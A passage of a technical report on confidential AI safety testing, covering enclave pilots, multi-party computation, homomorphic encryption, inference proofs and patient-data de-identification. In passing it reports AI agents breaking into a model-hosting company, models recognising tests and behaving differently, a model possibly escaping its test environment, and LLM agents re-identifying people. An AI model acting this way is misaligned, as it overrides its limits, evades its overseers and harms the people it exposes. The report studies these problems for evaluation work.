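Isaac and colleagues call this the world's first double-blind evaluation of a "proprietary, frontier class AI model". The weights were proprietary, but "frontier class" is a generous term for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google introduced in July 2025 as the fastest and cheapest model in the Gemini 2.5 family. By March 2026, Google's *Model Evaluation* (2026) reported results for a successor, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

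A small, older model is a sensible choice for a first attempt because it fits on one GPU and a leak would do less harm. But testing one doesn't show whether a developer would put its newest model into such an enclave before release, when an outside safety test matters most.

OpenMined goes further and says that every earlier AI evaluation had forced one side to take the risk. That seems too sweeping, because Trask and colleagues cite work by MedPerf, MLCommons' platform for testing medical AI, which had already evaluated encrypted medical imaging models in the same Google cloud product. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that, as far as the team knows, this was the first time one organisation's closed benchmark was used to evaluate another's proprietary language model without either having to reveal its secret to the other.

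### What AVERI had to take on trust

Isaac and colleagues write that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts" and that cryptography can verify this. Trask and colleagues also mention cryptographic guarantees, but near the end of their report they describe three ways in which the pilot fell short of their design.

| What the design calls for | What the pilot had | What AVERI relied on |
|---|---|---|
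| The evaluator reads the developer's code, or a tool checks that the hidden parts call only approved functions | Some of Google's proprietary functions remained, and not all of the code was open to inspection or checking | Google's word about the rest of the code |
| Anyone can rebuild the software above the chip's firmware and get the same hash | Google publishes the operating system's source and the expected hashes, but outsiders can't reproduce the individual builds | Google's build process, which an outside party had validated |
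| Each side verifies the attestation report for itself | Google's services signed and verified the report | Google's verification |

The unchecked code is the most serious of these gaps. Allow-lists work for code that only calls public libraries, but Gemini's code also uses Google's internal functions. Replacing them all would have taken too much engineering work for the project. Trask and colleagues say that AVERI knew about this gap and accepted it.

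That code is part of the software that runs the model, and this software has to handle the prompts in readable form. If one of the hidden functions had copied the prompts somewhere Google could reach, the attestation report would still have been accurate. Newer models may well make the problem worse if developers write more custom code to run them efficiently.

The builds can't be reproduced because each one takes private signing keys as an input, and Google can't hand those out. The verification problem looks easier to fix, since Google now lets customers of this cloud product have Intel check the reports instead.

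In all three cases AVERI had to trust Google, the company it was trying to hide the prompts from. Reading a customer's data in an enclave is supposed to require the cloud provider and the chip maker to collude. In this pilot, Google might have been able to read the prompts without the chip maker's help, because its unreviewed code was running inside the enclave.

Google could not see the prompts in the ordinary course of running the test, but AVERI had to trust that it had not built a way to see them. Nothing suggests that Google tried, and the enclave still guards well against accidental leaks.

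Google's own secret was safer because the weights stayed on a Google machine and AVERI received only text. Trask and colleagues do not report any attempt from either side to break the protection, so the pilot does not show how well it would withstand an attack.

### A result that only AVERI and Google know

The public never learned how Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite performed. AVERI gave Google a confidential report with qualitative findings and some small-scale numbers, according to MINT's summary of an account of the pilot by AVERI's Carly Tryens. Isaac and colleagues refer readers to the technical report for "our methodology and findings", but it contains no safety score and no description of how the model responded.

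Leaving out a score was reasonable, because the aim was to try the method and a score from a small sample of prompts would be imprecise. But without a score, outsiders learn nothing from the pilot about the model's safety.

AVERI's report to Google could also leak information about the prompts, and no enclave can prevent that. A developer needs to know roughly what a weakness is to fix it, but a detailed description of failures would reveal something about the prompts that caused them. Singh and colleagues' experiment with Chatbot Arena data suggests that a developer can gain from knowing the general kind of question, even without the exact wording. An evaluator that wants to reuse its prompts therefore has to be careful about what it reports.

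When asked on X whether DeepMind had funded the work, Brundage said AVERI was not paid for it and cited the institute's policy of refusing cash from frontier AI companies and their executives. AVERI does accept free use of models from several developers, including Google DeepMind. To fund auditing on a larger scale, Brundage suggested pooling money from the industry or requiring audited companies to pay without letting them choose their auditors.

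All the first-hand accounts come from participants. The technical report has 30 authors, half of whom list an affiliation with Google, and the lead author, Andrew Trask, lists both Google and OpenMined. AVERI contributed four authors, MLCommons two and the Singapore institute one. Their involvement probably explains why the report describes its own shortcomings so knowledgeably. Nobody without a stake in the method has yet published an examination of the setup.

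### Tests that need more than prompts

AVERI sent prompts and read answers, which is black-box access. It could have done the same through Google's ordinary interface, so the enclave added secrecy but gave no deeper access to the model. Some safety tests need deeper access so that evaluators can read the signals inside the model while it answers, or alter them to see how its behaviour changes.

An enclave that already contains the weights could in principle run such tests too. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave hosting, describes working with Alejandro Tlaie Boria of Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on grey-box evaluations of model weights. In the company's account of its own product, the auditor supplies a dataset and the code to run it, the developer supplies the weights, and the auditor receives only the results.

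The approach suits other investigations poorly. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent review appeared on 26 August, the day before Google's announcement. MINT reports that its three authors spent six days on OpenAI's premises and used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct how the agents had communicated. The scope agreed with OpenAI excluded how the behaviour arose in training.

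Investigators like these don't know in advance what they will need to ask. They follow up when they read something odd, but PySyft requires them to write each question as code and wait for approval. At the pace of the 2024 pilot, each question would take about half an hour, with everyone on the call.

Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model with advanced hacking skills tried to change its own weights or break out of its test environment, the enclave's hash would stop matching and the machine would halt at once. The pilot didn't try this. It would require something that keeps measuring while the model runs, whereas the hashes described so far record software as it loads.

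### Lawyers and code reviewers

Trask and colleagues say that legal agreements and code review, not computing cost, now hold back double-blind tests. The published evidence for this plausible claim is thin. They cite the 2024 pilot, with its half-hour call about GPT-2, but don't say how many weeks the Gemini pilot took to arrange or how many people reviewed the code. OpenMined does thank Google's security, legal and engineering staff for engaging with unfamiliar infrastructure, which suggests that a fair number of people were involved. It would be most useful to know how long the Singapore test took to set up after AVERI's. If the second approval went much faster, the overhead comes largely from doing this for the first time; otherwise, every new evaluator can expect a similar wait.

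The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the Dailymotion project, where Beers and Toner said the technology had removed the need for an extensive legal review. The stakes may explain the difference. Dailymotion was letting approved code run on a table of video data, and the researchers had nothing to keep secret. In the Gemini pilot, two organisations each put something valuable on a machine that also ran the other's code, and each had to verify that the protection worked. The enclave reduces how much they need to trust each other, but someone still has to read the code, check the hashes and decide what the result may contain.

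Some of that work has to be repeated. PySyft runs only code that both sides have approved, so the chemistry institute would presumably need a new approval if it found a bug in its evaluation code halfway through. Reusing reviewed code for many sets of questions would help, as would standard contracts.

Participants in the 2024 call wanted something like the lock icon in a web browser, which indicates that a connection is secure without displaying the certificates behind it. Trask and colleagues now describe this as the long-term goal. The browser icon works because browser makers have already decided whose certificates to accept. A lock icon for AI tests would likewise require someone to review the software beforehand, and both the developer and the evaluator would have to trust that reviewer.

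The need for a quicker procedure may soon grow. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to commission independent audits every year from January 2028. MINT notes that AVERI endorsed the bill. It also reports Tryens's view that such laws require audits to be secure and private but give auditors little guidance on how to make them so.

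In March 2026, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a cooperative research agreement between OpenMined and the US agency's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They will use PySyft and its successors to study how to test AI systems when the data, the model or the benchmark has to stay confidential. NIST expects the research to inform voluntary standards and recommended practices. Its examples of what to measure include AI's effect on workers' productivity. The announcement names no AI company as a partner and reports no test.

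The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, already has a use for such a method. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses, which Scale AI developed with the centre. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said it was key that the questions were new to every model. Scale has since run about 30 frontier models on them. If Scale used a developer's ordinary interface to reach any of those models, that developer's servers received the questions in readable form.

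## Cryptographic methods that need no trusted chip

The double-blind pilots depended on chips from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA, and the attacks of 2025 showed that someone with access to the server room can defeat the protection in the main processor. Cryptography offers ways to test a model without trusting a chip maker. Secure multi-party computation and homomorphic encryption can hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the evaluator. A zero-knowledge proof establishes that an answer came from a particular set of weights, without revealing them. All of these methods take far more computing than an enclave does, though the computing needed for proofs fell sharply in 2026.

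### Splitting secrets into shares

In secure multi-party computation, the institute and the developer each split their secrets into random pieces, called shares, and calculate with those. Suppose one of the numbers encoding the institute's question is 7. The institute picks a random number between 0 and 100, say 60, and keeps it. It sends the developer 48, so that the two shares add up to 7 modulo 101. Counting modulo 101 starts again at 0 after 100, so 60 + 48 = 108 becomes 7. The developer can't work out the secret from 48, because for every possible secret there is exactly one institute share that would fit.

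The developer splits one of its weights, 5, in the same way, sending 90 and keeping 16. To add the two secrets, each side adds the shares it holds. The institute gets 60 + 90 = 150, or 49 modulo 101, and the developer gets 48 + 16 = 64. These results sum to 113, or 12 modulo 101, which is 7 + 5. Neither side has to send anything during the addition.

Multiplication is harder, and a model constantly multiplies the numbers that encode a question by its weights. The product (60 + 48) × (90 + 16) expands into four smaller products. The institute can calculate 60 × 90 alone, and the developer can calculate 48 × 16, but 60 × 16 and 48 × 90 each need one number from each side. If the two exchanged those numbers, they could reconstruct each other's secrets.

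The usual solution is to prepare a "Beaver triple": two random numbers and their product. Each side holds a share of each number, but neither knows the numbers.

| Number | Institute's share | Developer's share |
|---|---|---|
| Question value, 7 | 60 | 48 |
| Weight, 5 | 90 | 16 |
| First random number, 4 | 30 | 75 |
| Second random number, 3 | 50 | 54 |
| Product of the random numbers, 12 | 80 | 33 |

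Each side subtracts its share of the first random number from its share of the question value, and they exchange the results. The institute sends 30 and the developer sends 74 (48 − 75, modulo 101), so both learn that the difference is 3. They do the same with the weight and the second random number, and get a difference of 2. The differences reveal nothing about the secrets to someone who doesn't know the random numbers.

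The product they want can be written as (4 + 3) × (3 + 2), or 12 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 4 + 3 × 2. Both sides know the differences, 4 and 3, and hold shares of the other two numbers and of their product, so each can calculate its share of the total. The institute gets 94 and the developer gets 42. These add up to 136, which is 35 modulo 101, and 35 is 7 × 5.

That one multiplication needed an exchange of messages and a triple that can't be used again, because reusing it would reveal the difference between two secrets. A model with 7 billion weights performs roughly 7 billion multiplications for every token it processes. Programs bundle the messages, but the model's layers run in order, so each layer has to wait for the previous layer's exchange. Other operations need longer protocols. For example, many models set negative numbers to zero, but neither side can tell from its own share whether a number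 is negative.

### What TRUCE measured

*TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) made an early comparison of ways to run a private benchmark and introduced an open-source platform that supports five of them. The evaluator can trust the developer and use its interface, the benchmark owner can run an open model itself, or both sides can give their secrets to a third party. The other two are an enclave and EzPC, a system for secure multi-party computation developed at Microsoft Research, where the team works.

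Llama 2, a model with 7 billion parameters, took 0.053 seconds to process a sample of 100 tokens on an unprotected H100, 0.054 seconds in an enclave and 12.3 seconds with EzPC, about 230 times as long as on the unprotected chip. The enclave needed 25.5 gigabytes of data to load the model and 5,153 test samples. EzPC sent about 199,000 gigabytes back and forth for the same samples, or 39 gigabytes per sample. That figure is somewhat puzzling, because another language model in the comparison took nearly the same time per sample with only 15 gigabytes, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

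Rajore and colleagues call these costs "tractable", which is fair for some tests. Running 300 samples would take about an hour on their equipment, which had a 24-gigabit connection between the two sides. It would also generate nearly 12 terabytes of traffic, which would take about a day to send over a 1-gigabit connection.

A chemistry test would probably take much longer because it needs written answers. A processing time of 0.053 seconds is too short for a model of this size to write 100 tokens one after another, so the researchers most likely measured how long it took to read 100 tokens and predict the next one. A 200-token answer needs 200 predictions, so at 12.3 seconds each, 300 answers would take more than eight days. Reusing work from earlier tokens would shorten that, but the two sides would still have to exchange messages for every new token.

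The method also has requirements that developers may reject. Both sides have to know the model's architecture, whereas an enclave can keep it secret. The fastest protocols assume that both sides run the agreed code faithfully, which cryptographers call semi-honest behaviour. Some protocols tolerate cheating, but even they don't by themselves establish that the weights a developer supplies are those of the model it plans to release. The institute would also need powerful hardware of its own, since each side in the TRUCE test used a machine with an H100.

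Progress since then looks steady but modest. *FuseFSS* (2026) improves on SIGMA, the software behind the EzPC measurements. On BERT-large, a much smaller and older language model, it cut running time by 26 percent and traffic by 16 percent. A similar gain on Llama 2 would still leave about 9 seconds per sample. These running times exclude the time needed to prepare the random material, which *FuseFSS* reports separately.

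Adding participants slows the computation. In *Federated Inference* (2026), increasing the number of parties from two to five raised the time to run small neural networks from under a second to several seconds, not counting network delay. The slowdown would matter if several benchmark owners wanted to pool their questions without showing them to one another.

### Calculating on encrypted questions

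With homomorphic encryption, only the institute needs a decryption key. It encrypts its questions and sends them to the developer, who runs the model on the encrypted data and returns encrypted answers for the institute to decrypt. The developer can't read the questions or the answers, and the weights never leave its machines. The two sides don't need to keep exchanging messages during the calculation, so a slow connection matters less than with secret sharing.

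The developer's computers carry out most of the extra computation. Encrypted numbers take up much more space than ordinary ones, and the encryption hides each message under a little random noise that grows with every operation, especially multiplication. If the noise grows too much, nobody can recover the message. The developer therefore has to periodically run a computationally demanding procedure, called bootstrapping, that reduces the noise so the calculation can continue.

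Non-linear steps make this worse. The most common scheme for language models can add and multiply encrypted numbers, but the developer can't check whether one is above zero without reading it. The developer has to replace the check with a polynomial, a formula built from additions and multiplications that approximates the result within a certain range. A more accurate polynomial needs more multiplications, which add noise and require more bootstrapping. The same problem affects the exponentials and divisions that a model uses to calculate how much attention to give each earlier word.

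*ENSI* (2025) names non-linear functions and large matrix multiplications as the main bottlenecks. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GPU Acceleration of TFHE-Based High-Precision Nonlinear Layers for Encrypted LLM Inference*, likewise write that the non-linear steps are hard to make both efficient and precise with current methods. Their system uses a different scheme, which looks up function values in an encrypted table.

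Researchers have nevertheless run real language models this way. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, processed a 128-token input through all 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model on a single H100. *Cerium* (2025) used the same model and prompt length, and measured the time to the first token of the answer. Its small token limit ruled out the standard language-model benchmarks, so the researchers checked accuracy with multiple-choice questions. A 128-token limit would leave room for a short chemistry question but not a detailed answer.

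Hiding the questions takes much less computation if the weights are public. In *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026), the user adds a random mask to the numbers it sends. The server multiplies the masked numbers by the model's weights, and the user subtracts the mask's contribution from the result. The server does no more work than usual. But calculating the mask's contribution requires the weights, so the method can't protect a proprietary model from the institute.

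### Proving which model produced the score

Even if an institute hides its questions perfectly, it may not know which model answered them. Qu, Sun and colleagues note in *zkGPT* that a provider may secretly use a smaller model to cut costs.

A zero-knowledge proof starts with a commitment, a short fingerprint of the weights that the developer publishes before the test. Rajore and colleagues compare a commitment to a locked box, because others can't see its contents and the owner can't change them after handing it over. If the developer commits before receiving the questions, it can't train the tested model on them.

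The developer then runs the model and proves that the committed weights produce the given answer to the question. *NanoZK* (2026) describes one way to do this, one layer at a time. The developer fingerprints the numbers that pass from each layer to the next, and proves separately that each layer calculated its output correctly. The institute compares the fingerprint of the weights with the one the developer announced, then checks the proofs for all the layers. If a fixed program grades the answers, the developer can also prove that the grading and the final count are correct.

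A proof of this kind hides the weights from the institute, but the developer has to see the questions to produce it, so it can't provide a double-blind test on its own. It is better suited to the edit problem, which is confirming that the tested model is the one the company later releases. If the developer also attaches proofs to its ordinary replies, users can check that the fingerprint is still the same.

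A valid proof also doesn't show that the test was good. The questions could be trivial or already have been in the training data when the developer made its commitment. The grading program could count evasive answers as safe. A developer could also test 27 variants and publish a valid proof for only the best one.

Rajore and colleagues suggest a partial check on the questions. The benchmark owner commits to every question separately, which prevents the owner from swapping in better ones after learning which the auditor wants to see. The auditor then picks 100 at random for the owner to reveal. If fewer than 95 percent of the whole set were good, the chance that all 100 revealed questions would be good is below 0.6 percent. But an institute with 300 questions would have to show the auditor a third of them, and someone would still have to decide what makes a question good.

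### How the cost of proofs fell

Until recently, computing time alone made proofs impractical for large models. *DiFR* (2025) cites one system that needed 2,646 seconds per token for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and another, zkLLM, that took 803 seconds to prove one pass through the 13-billion-parameter version. It repeats an estimate that proving a 2,000-token answer would therefore take 18 days.

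That estimate is probably far too high because it assumes a new proof for every token. *Sable* (2026) gives zkLLM's proving time on the same model as 30.2 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, so the 803 seconds covered about 2,000 tokens. Once an answer exists, one pass can in principle check all of it. In *DeepProve*, Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) do this by proving that the finished sequence is correct.

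Non-linear steps are slow to prove here too. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) found that softmax, which turns a model's raw scores into proportions, took 56 to 64 percent of the proving time on four models with a little over a billion parameters each.

At a workshop in May 2026, researchers discussed real-time proofs for frontier models as increasingly plausible "in coming years", according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026). In November, Anthropic released FlashProve, built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports the main measurements, made on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. Committing to the weights took 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. After that, one H100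 could prove about 110 tokens per second. An earlier system needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model, according to Constantin's *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026).

A proof still takes 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. The rate of 110 tokens per second is for bulk work, and Merbaum and colleagues quote 58.8 seconds to prove a single next token after a 1,024-token prompt. The bulk rate matters more for a planned test. Three hundred requests of 1,024 tokens each would take about 47 minutes to prove on one GPU, and the institute would need roughly an hour and a half to check the proofs on an ordinary processor.

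The restrictions are a bigger obstacle. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists several from Anthropic's technical report. A request can't exceed 1,024 tokens, and the model has to be a mixture of experts, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. The proof doesn't hide the architecture, and the time needed to generate it might reveal something about the weights.

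FlashProve also proves a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and picks its output by a fixed rule. Commercial services normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the researchers compared 192 replies from ordinary inference with the whole-number version, and none matched its top choice at every position. A developer could serve the whole-number version to its customers, or the institute could accept small deviations and get a weaker guarantee.

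Methods that need no trusted chip still require trust in software. Anthropic wrote its security proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical arguments. But according to Help Net Security, the team doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

Checking only part of the calculation takes less computation. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the developer commits to a record of everything the model calculated, which takes 5.8 milliseconds, and then reveals a small portion for checking. The revealed portion includes some of the weights, so a developer would have to limit how often it allowed these checks.

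### The costs side by side

The figures in the table come from different hardware and tasks, so only the large gaps between them are meaningful. The 1 percent loss for the enclave is also at the low end, since other teams measured losses of up to 39 percent.

| Method | Source | Model (parameters) | Cost | What stays secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave | Rajore and colleagues | Llama 2 (7 billion) | 0.054 seconds per sample, 1% more than unprotected; 25.5 GB in total | Questions and weights |
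| Secure multi-party computation | Rajore and colleagues | Llama 2 (7 billion) | 12.3 seconds and 39 GB per sample | Questions and weights |
| Homomorphic encryption | Merbaum and colleagues | General estimate | Can be orders of magnitude above normal inference | Questions and weights |
| Proof (zkLLM) | *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* | Llama 2 (7 billion) | 388 seconds per proof; 183 kB; 2.4 seconds to check | Weights |
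| Proof (DeepProve) | Gailly and colleagues | GPT-2 (124 million) and Gemma 3 | 0.34 and 0.70 seconds per token; 1 to 3.7 seconds to check | Weights |
| Proof (Sable) | *Sable* | Qwen2.5 (32 billion) | 0.015 to 0.024 seconds per token | Not designed for secrecy |
| Proof (FlashProve) | Help Net Security | Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) | 0.009 seconds per token in bulk; 18.8 MB per request; 17 seconds to check | Weights |

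### Where these methods already work

Commitments can be used today and need very little computation. The institute can hash its question file together with a long random number, publish the hash before the test and later show an auditor that it didn't change the questions. The developer can do the same with its weights. Rajore and colleagues point out that commitments also work well with enclaves, because an enclave can open the commitment and use exactly those questions without a zero-knowledge proof. An enclave could check the weights in the same way, which would help with the edit problem and add very little computation.

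Secure multi-party computation is better suited to scoring a model's answers than to running the model. If three evaluators want to publish a combined failure rate without revealing their own results, they only need to add shares, as in the example with 7 and 5. Checking a few hundred multiple-choice answers against a secret answer key also takes little computation. The developer would still see the questions but wouldn't learn which answers counted as correct.

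Cryptographic evaluation is also feasible for small models. Rajore and colleagues ran BERT-Base, a small text classifier, under EzPC in 1.3 seconds per sample with 0.8 gigabytes of traffic. A developer might accept that delay and traffic when testing a compact filter that screens prompts for dangerous requests. Homomorphic encryption also suits narrow tasks better than long conversations. Mastercard has tried it for sharing information about financial crime.

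None of these methods is ready for a double-blind test of a large proprietary model that writes long answers. Secure multi-party computation would take days and require the developer to disclose the model's architecture. The published homomorphic systems handle short prompts on models far smaller than the leading ones. FlashProve can handle a model that large, but the developer sees every question. It is an unmaintained research artefact, according to its code repository, and Ticong reports that Anthropic has not announced any plan to use it in its commercial Claude services.

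## Using personal records as test data: de-identification, synthetic data and added noise

An enclave can hide patients' messages from the company that runs the computer, but someone still has to read them to judge whether a chatbot gave good advice. A hospital that uses an outside evaluator can protect patients' privacy by removing identifying details from real conversations, replacing the records with artificial ones, or releasing only statistics with random noise added. All three make the test less informative, and the loss tends to be greatest for unusual patients.

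### Why testers want real conversations

Many medical benchmarks resemble written exams. *AutoMedic* (2025) points out that they don't measure whether a model can draw information out of a patient, which is a large part of a clinician's work. Real patients forget things, contradict themselves and describe symptoms vaguely. When *VeriSim* (2026) simulated patients who communicate like this, the diagnostic score of the medical model Meditron-70B fell from 78.4 to 62.8, and that of the smaller BioMistral-7B fell from 64.2 to 41.8. Both models are more than two years old, so current ones may score higher.

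Models can also detect when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and ordinary use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38 percent of real ChatGPT conversations.

The team, which works at OpenAI, therefore built a test from real ChatGPT conversations, using only those from users who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. They removed identifying information automatically and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. A new model then wrote the next reply, and an automated grader checked it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four model releases. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed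 by a factor of at least 1.5 after release, this method predicted the direction correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a set of prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before. This comparison covers only disallowed content, such as sexual material. The method could also be badly wrong, as when one misbehaviour turned out to be 21 times as common as predicted.

Outsiders don't have OpenAI's traffic, so Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains chats that volunteers had with older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024. Predictions based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is still useful, but no comparable public collection is likely to match one hospital's patients. A bank testing its assistant has the same problem, because the right answer to a customer who disputes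 a payment depends on that customer's transactions.

An outside tester would learn a great deal from these records. A single message may mention a patient's pregnancy, a drug they have stopped taking and where they work. Anyone who can identify the patient then knows all of this about them.

### What de-identification removes

De-identification means removing details that point to a person. The US health privacy law HIPAA offers hospitals a checklist, called Safe Harbor, of 18 categories of identifier to remove, including names, addresses and dates of birth. Countries' laws differ on whether the remaining text is still personal data.

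Hospitals have too many notes for staff to check for identifying details by hand, so they use software. Older tools search for patterns and look words up in dictionaries of names, while newer ones use language models. The strongest of these models mostly run on other companies' servers. According to *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026), data agreements and hospital policies often forbid sending notes there.

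De-identification software can miss names and can also remove too much. *TIDE 2.0* (2026) reports a physician review in which most of the false detections changed the clinical meaning of a note. *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025) likewise warns that faulty de-identification can change clinically relevant facts. For instance, a tool that mistook "Parkinson's" for a surname would delete the diagnosis, and a grader might then mark the chatbot's sensible advice as wrong.

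Replacing each name with a realistic false one keeps the text readable. But if the software picks a new false name each time the same patient's name appears, a tester cannot follow that patient from one conversation to the next, and would not notice if the chatbot contradicted its earlier advice.

### How people become identifiable again

The facts left in a de-identified record can still identify someone when combined with other data, which is called a linkage attack. In 2000, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney showed that ZIP code, sex and date of birth together single out about 87 percent of Americans. She also found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in a supposedly anonymous dataset by matching it against public records. Her work influenced the Safe Harbor list, but the list was designed for tables, and free text contains many more identifying clues than tables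 do.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Paradox of De-identification*, tested re-identification on 222,949 clinical notes from 170,283 patients of a New York hospital. They ran standard de-identification software on the notes, then trained a small language model to guess six facts from the remaining text: the patient's sex, borough, type of insurance and neighbourhood income, and the year and month of the note. They then looked up all the patients who matched the guesses and picked one at random. If the guesses led to the right group half the time, and that group held 200 people, this method would find the right patient in 0.25 percent of cases.

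The best version of the attack reached 0.34 percent, about 37 times the rate from guessing the most common answers. In a dataset as large as MIMIC-IV, a widely used set of hospital records, that rate would expose about 170 people. The researchers gave their attacker a database of every patient, which few real attackers would have. But the model was tiny by current standards, and a real attacker could use social media to narrow the group instead of picking at random.

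Removing the identifiers did little to hide where patients lived. On a scale where 50 is guesswork and 100 is perfect, a model scored 82.78 at predicting a patient's borough from the original notes and 78.35 from the de-identified ones. Given only the diagnosis, it scored 58.57. A hospital can't remove the diagnosis from records used to test medical AI, so some of this leakage is unavoidable.

Language models that can search the web make it cheaper to re-identify people by linking records. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They removed the identifying details from the users' profiles and asked an AI agent to work out who the users were. The agent named 226 correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. The researchers acknowledge that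 people who link their accounts are easier to find than most. They also tried to identify scientists from redacted interviews that Anthropic had published. Of the 33 who had talked about their past research, they identified 9, as far as a manual check could establish.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the attack to all 1,250 of those interviews and found 43 matches, or 3.4 percent. Nobody has a list of the real identities, so Wen and Li also generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The five best setups identified 47.0 to 48.3 percent of these people. Three of the models could identify 15 to 28 percent without searching the web, from what they had learned in training.

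As a defence, Wen and Li then masked the names of people, places and organisations in a sample of interviews whose subjects the models had identified. At least one model still identified the person in 85.3 percent of them. Replacing identifying facts with plausible false ones worked better, halving the models' average success rate, but it is risky in a medical test, where a change of age or occupation can change the right answer.

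These results overstate the danger to a typical patient, because the people in the artificial interviews all had public web pages about their work. The 3.4 percent figure is probably a better guide to what a determined stranger could do with ordinary interviews. A tester who has signed a contract may also have no wish to identify anyone. But a hospital with 2,000 conversations would have to expect that some patients could be identified, most easily those with rare conditions or unusual jobs.

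### Replacing the records with synthetic ones

Synthetic data is meant to break the link to real people. A program learns the patterns in a set of real records and then generates artificial records with similar patterns. Singapore's privacy regulator, the Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), explains the process in its *Guide on Synthetic Data Generation* (2024). It revised the guide on 20 July 2026. The update reflects new uses and practices, according to Rahmat Lim's *IMDA and PDPC publish guides relating to generative AI* (2026), a law firm's summary.

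One of the simpler methods in the guide is the Gaussian copula. The program first records how the values in each column, such as patients' ages or blood pressures, are distributed. It then measures how strongly each pair of columns rises and falls together and stores the results in a table of correlations. To generate a new patient, it draws random values that follow those correlations and converts them to ages and blood pressures that fit the recorded distributions. Other methods use decision trees or neural networks, and some fine-tune a language model on the records.

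PDPC recommends three kinds of check on synthetic data. An integrity check confirms that the records are complete and valid, for example that every value is in the right format and within the allowed range. Fidelity measures compare the synthetic and real data, for example by checking whether each column has a similar spread of values and whether related columns are still related. A utility check involves training one model on real records and an identical one on synthetic records, then testing both on real records that neither has seen. If the scores are close, the synthetic data is a good replacement for real data in training. A safety tester needs to check instead whether the same chatbot gets the same score on synthetic and real patients.

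None of these checks reliably detects that a few unusual patients are missing. If 5 patients in 10,000 take a dangerous combination of drugs, losing them hardly changes any average. A Gaussian copula mainly captures relationships that hold across the whole dataset, so it may not capture a pattern found only in those five. PDPC also advises organisations to consider removing outliers when the purpose doesn't require them and the risk of re-identification is high. This is sensible for privacy, but the outliers in a safety test may be the patients whom the chatbot harms.

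Keeping them is risky because a generator trained on only a few such patients may reproduce them too closely. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) reports that attacks on synthetic data succeed mostly where the generator has overfitted in this way, and that they disproportionately affect under-represented groups. PDPC gives the example of a community hospital whose synthetic data suggests that it has exactly one male diabetic over 80, with an income between $100,000 and $200,000. Someone who knows that a particular 86-year-old man is the hospital's only male diabetic over 80 could then infer his income range.

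To estimate such risks, an organisation can hold back perhaps a fifth of the real records before training the generator. It then attacks the synthetic data twice, trying to infer facts about the people in the training set and about the people held back. Success against the held-back group reflects only general patterns, such as how often elderly diabetics have high blood pressure. If the attack works better against the training group, the generator has leaked something about individuals. PDPC says there is no universally accepted limit for this risk. Some organisations borrow a limit of 0.09, about one in eleven, from European and Canadian rules on publishing clinical data, although those rules use a different calculation.

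Synthetic data has an advantage when testers know which rare cases they want. The guide describes a payment company that generated unusual transactions and failure scenarios and, according to the supplier, tested far more situations than before. A hospital could similarly generate a thousand synthetic patients with the dangerous drug combination. This only works for dangers that someone has already thought of, while real conversations can also contain unexpected ones.

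The guide deals with tables and advises hiring experts for unstructured data such as text. Its detailed advice therefore largely does not cover chatbot tests.

### What happens to scores on synthetic data

Synthetic conversations still differ recognisably from real ones. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) compared AI-generated patients with actors who play patients for medical training. The AI patients used a wider vocabulary and too few of the fillers and hesitations of natural speech. In *Decoupling Patient Personas and Clinical Workflows* (2026), experts rated 50 real doctor–patient dialogues between 9.67 and 10 on various qualities, and 50 synthetic ones between 7.51 and 8.49. An AI judge gave the two sets nearly the same marks, so a hospital shouldn't rely on an AI judge to certify that its synthetic conversations are realistic.

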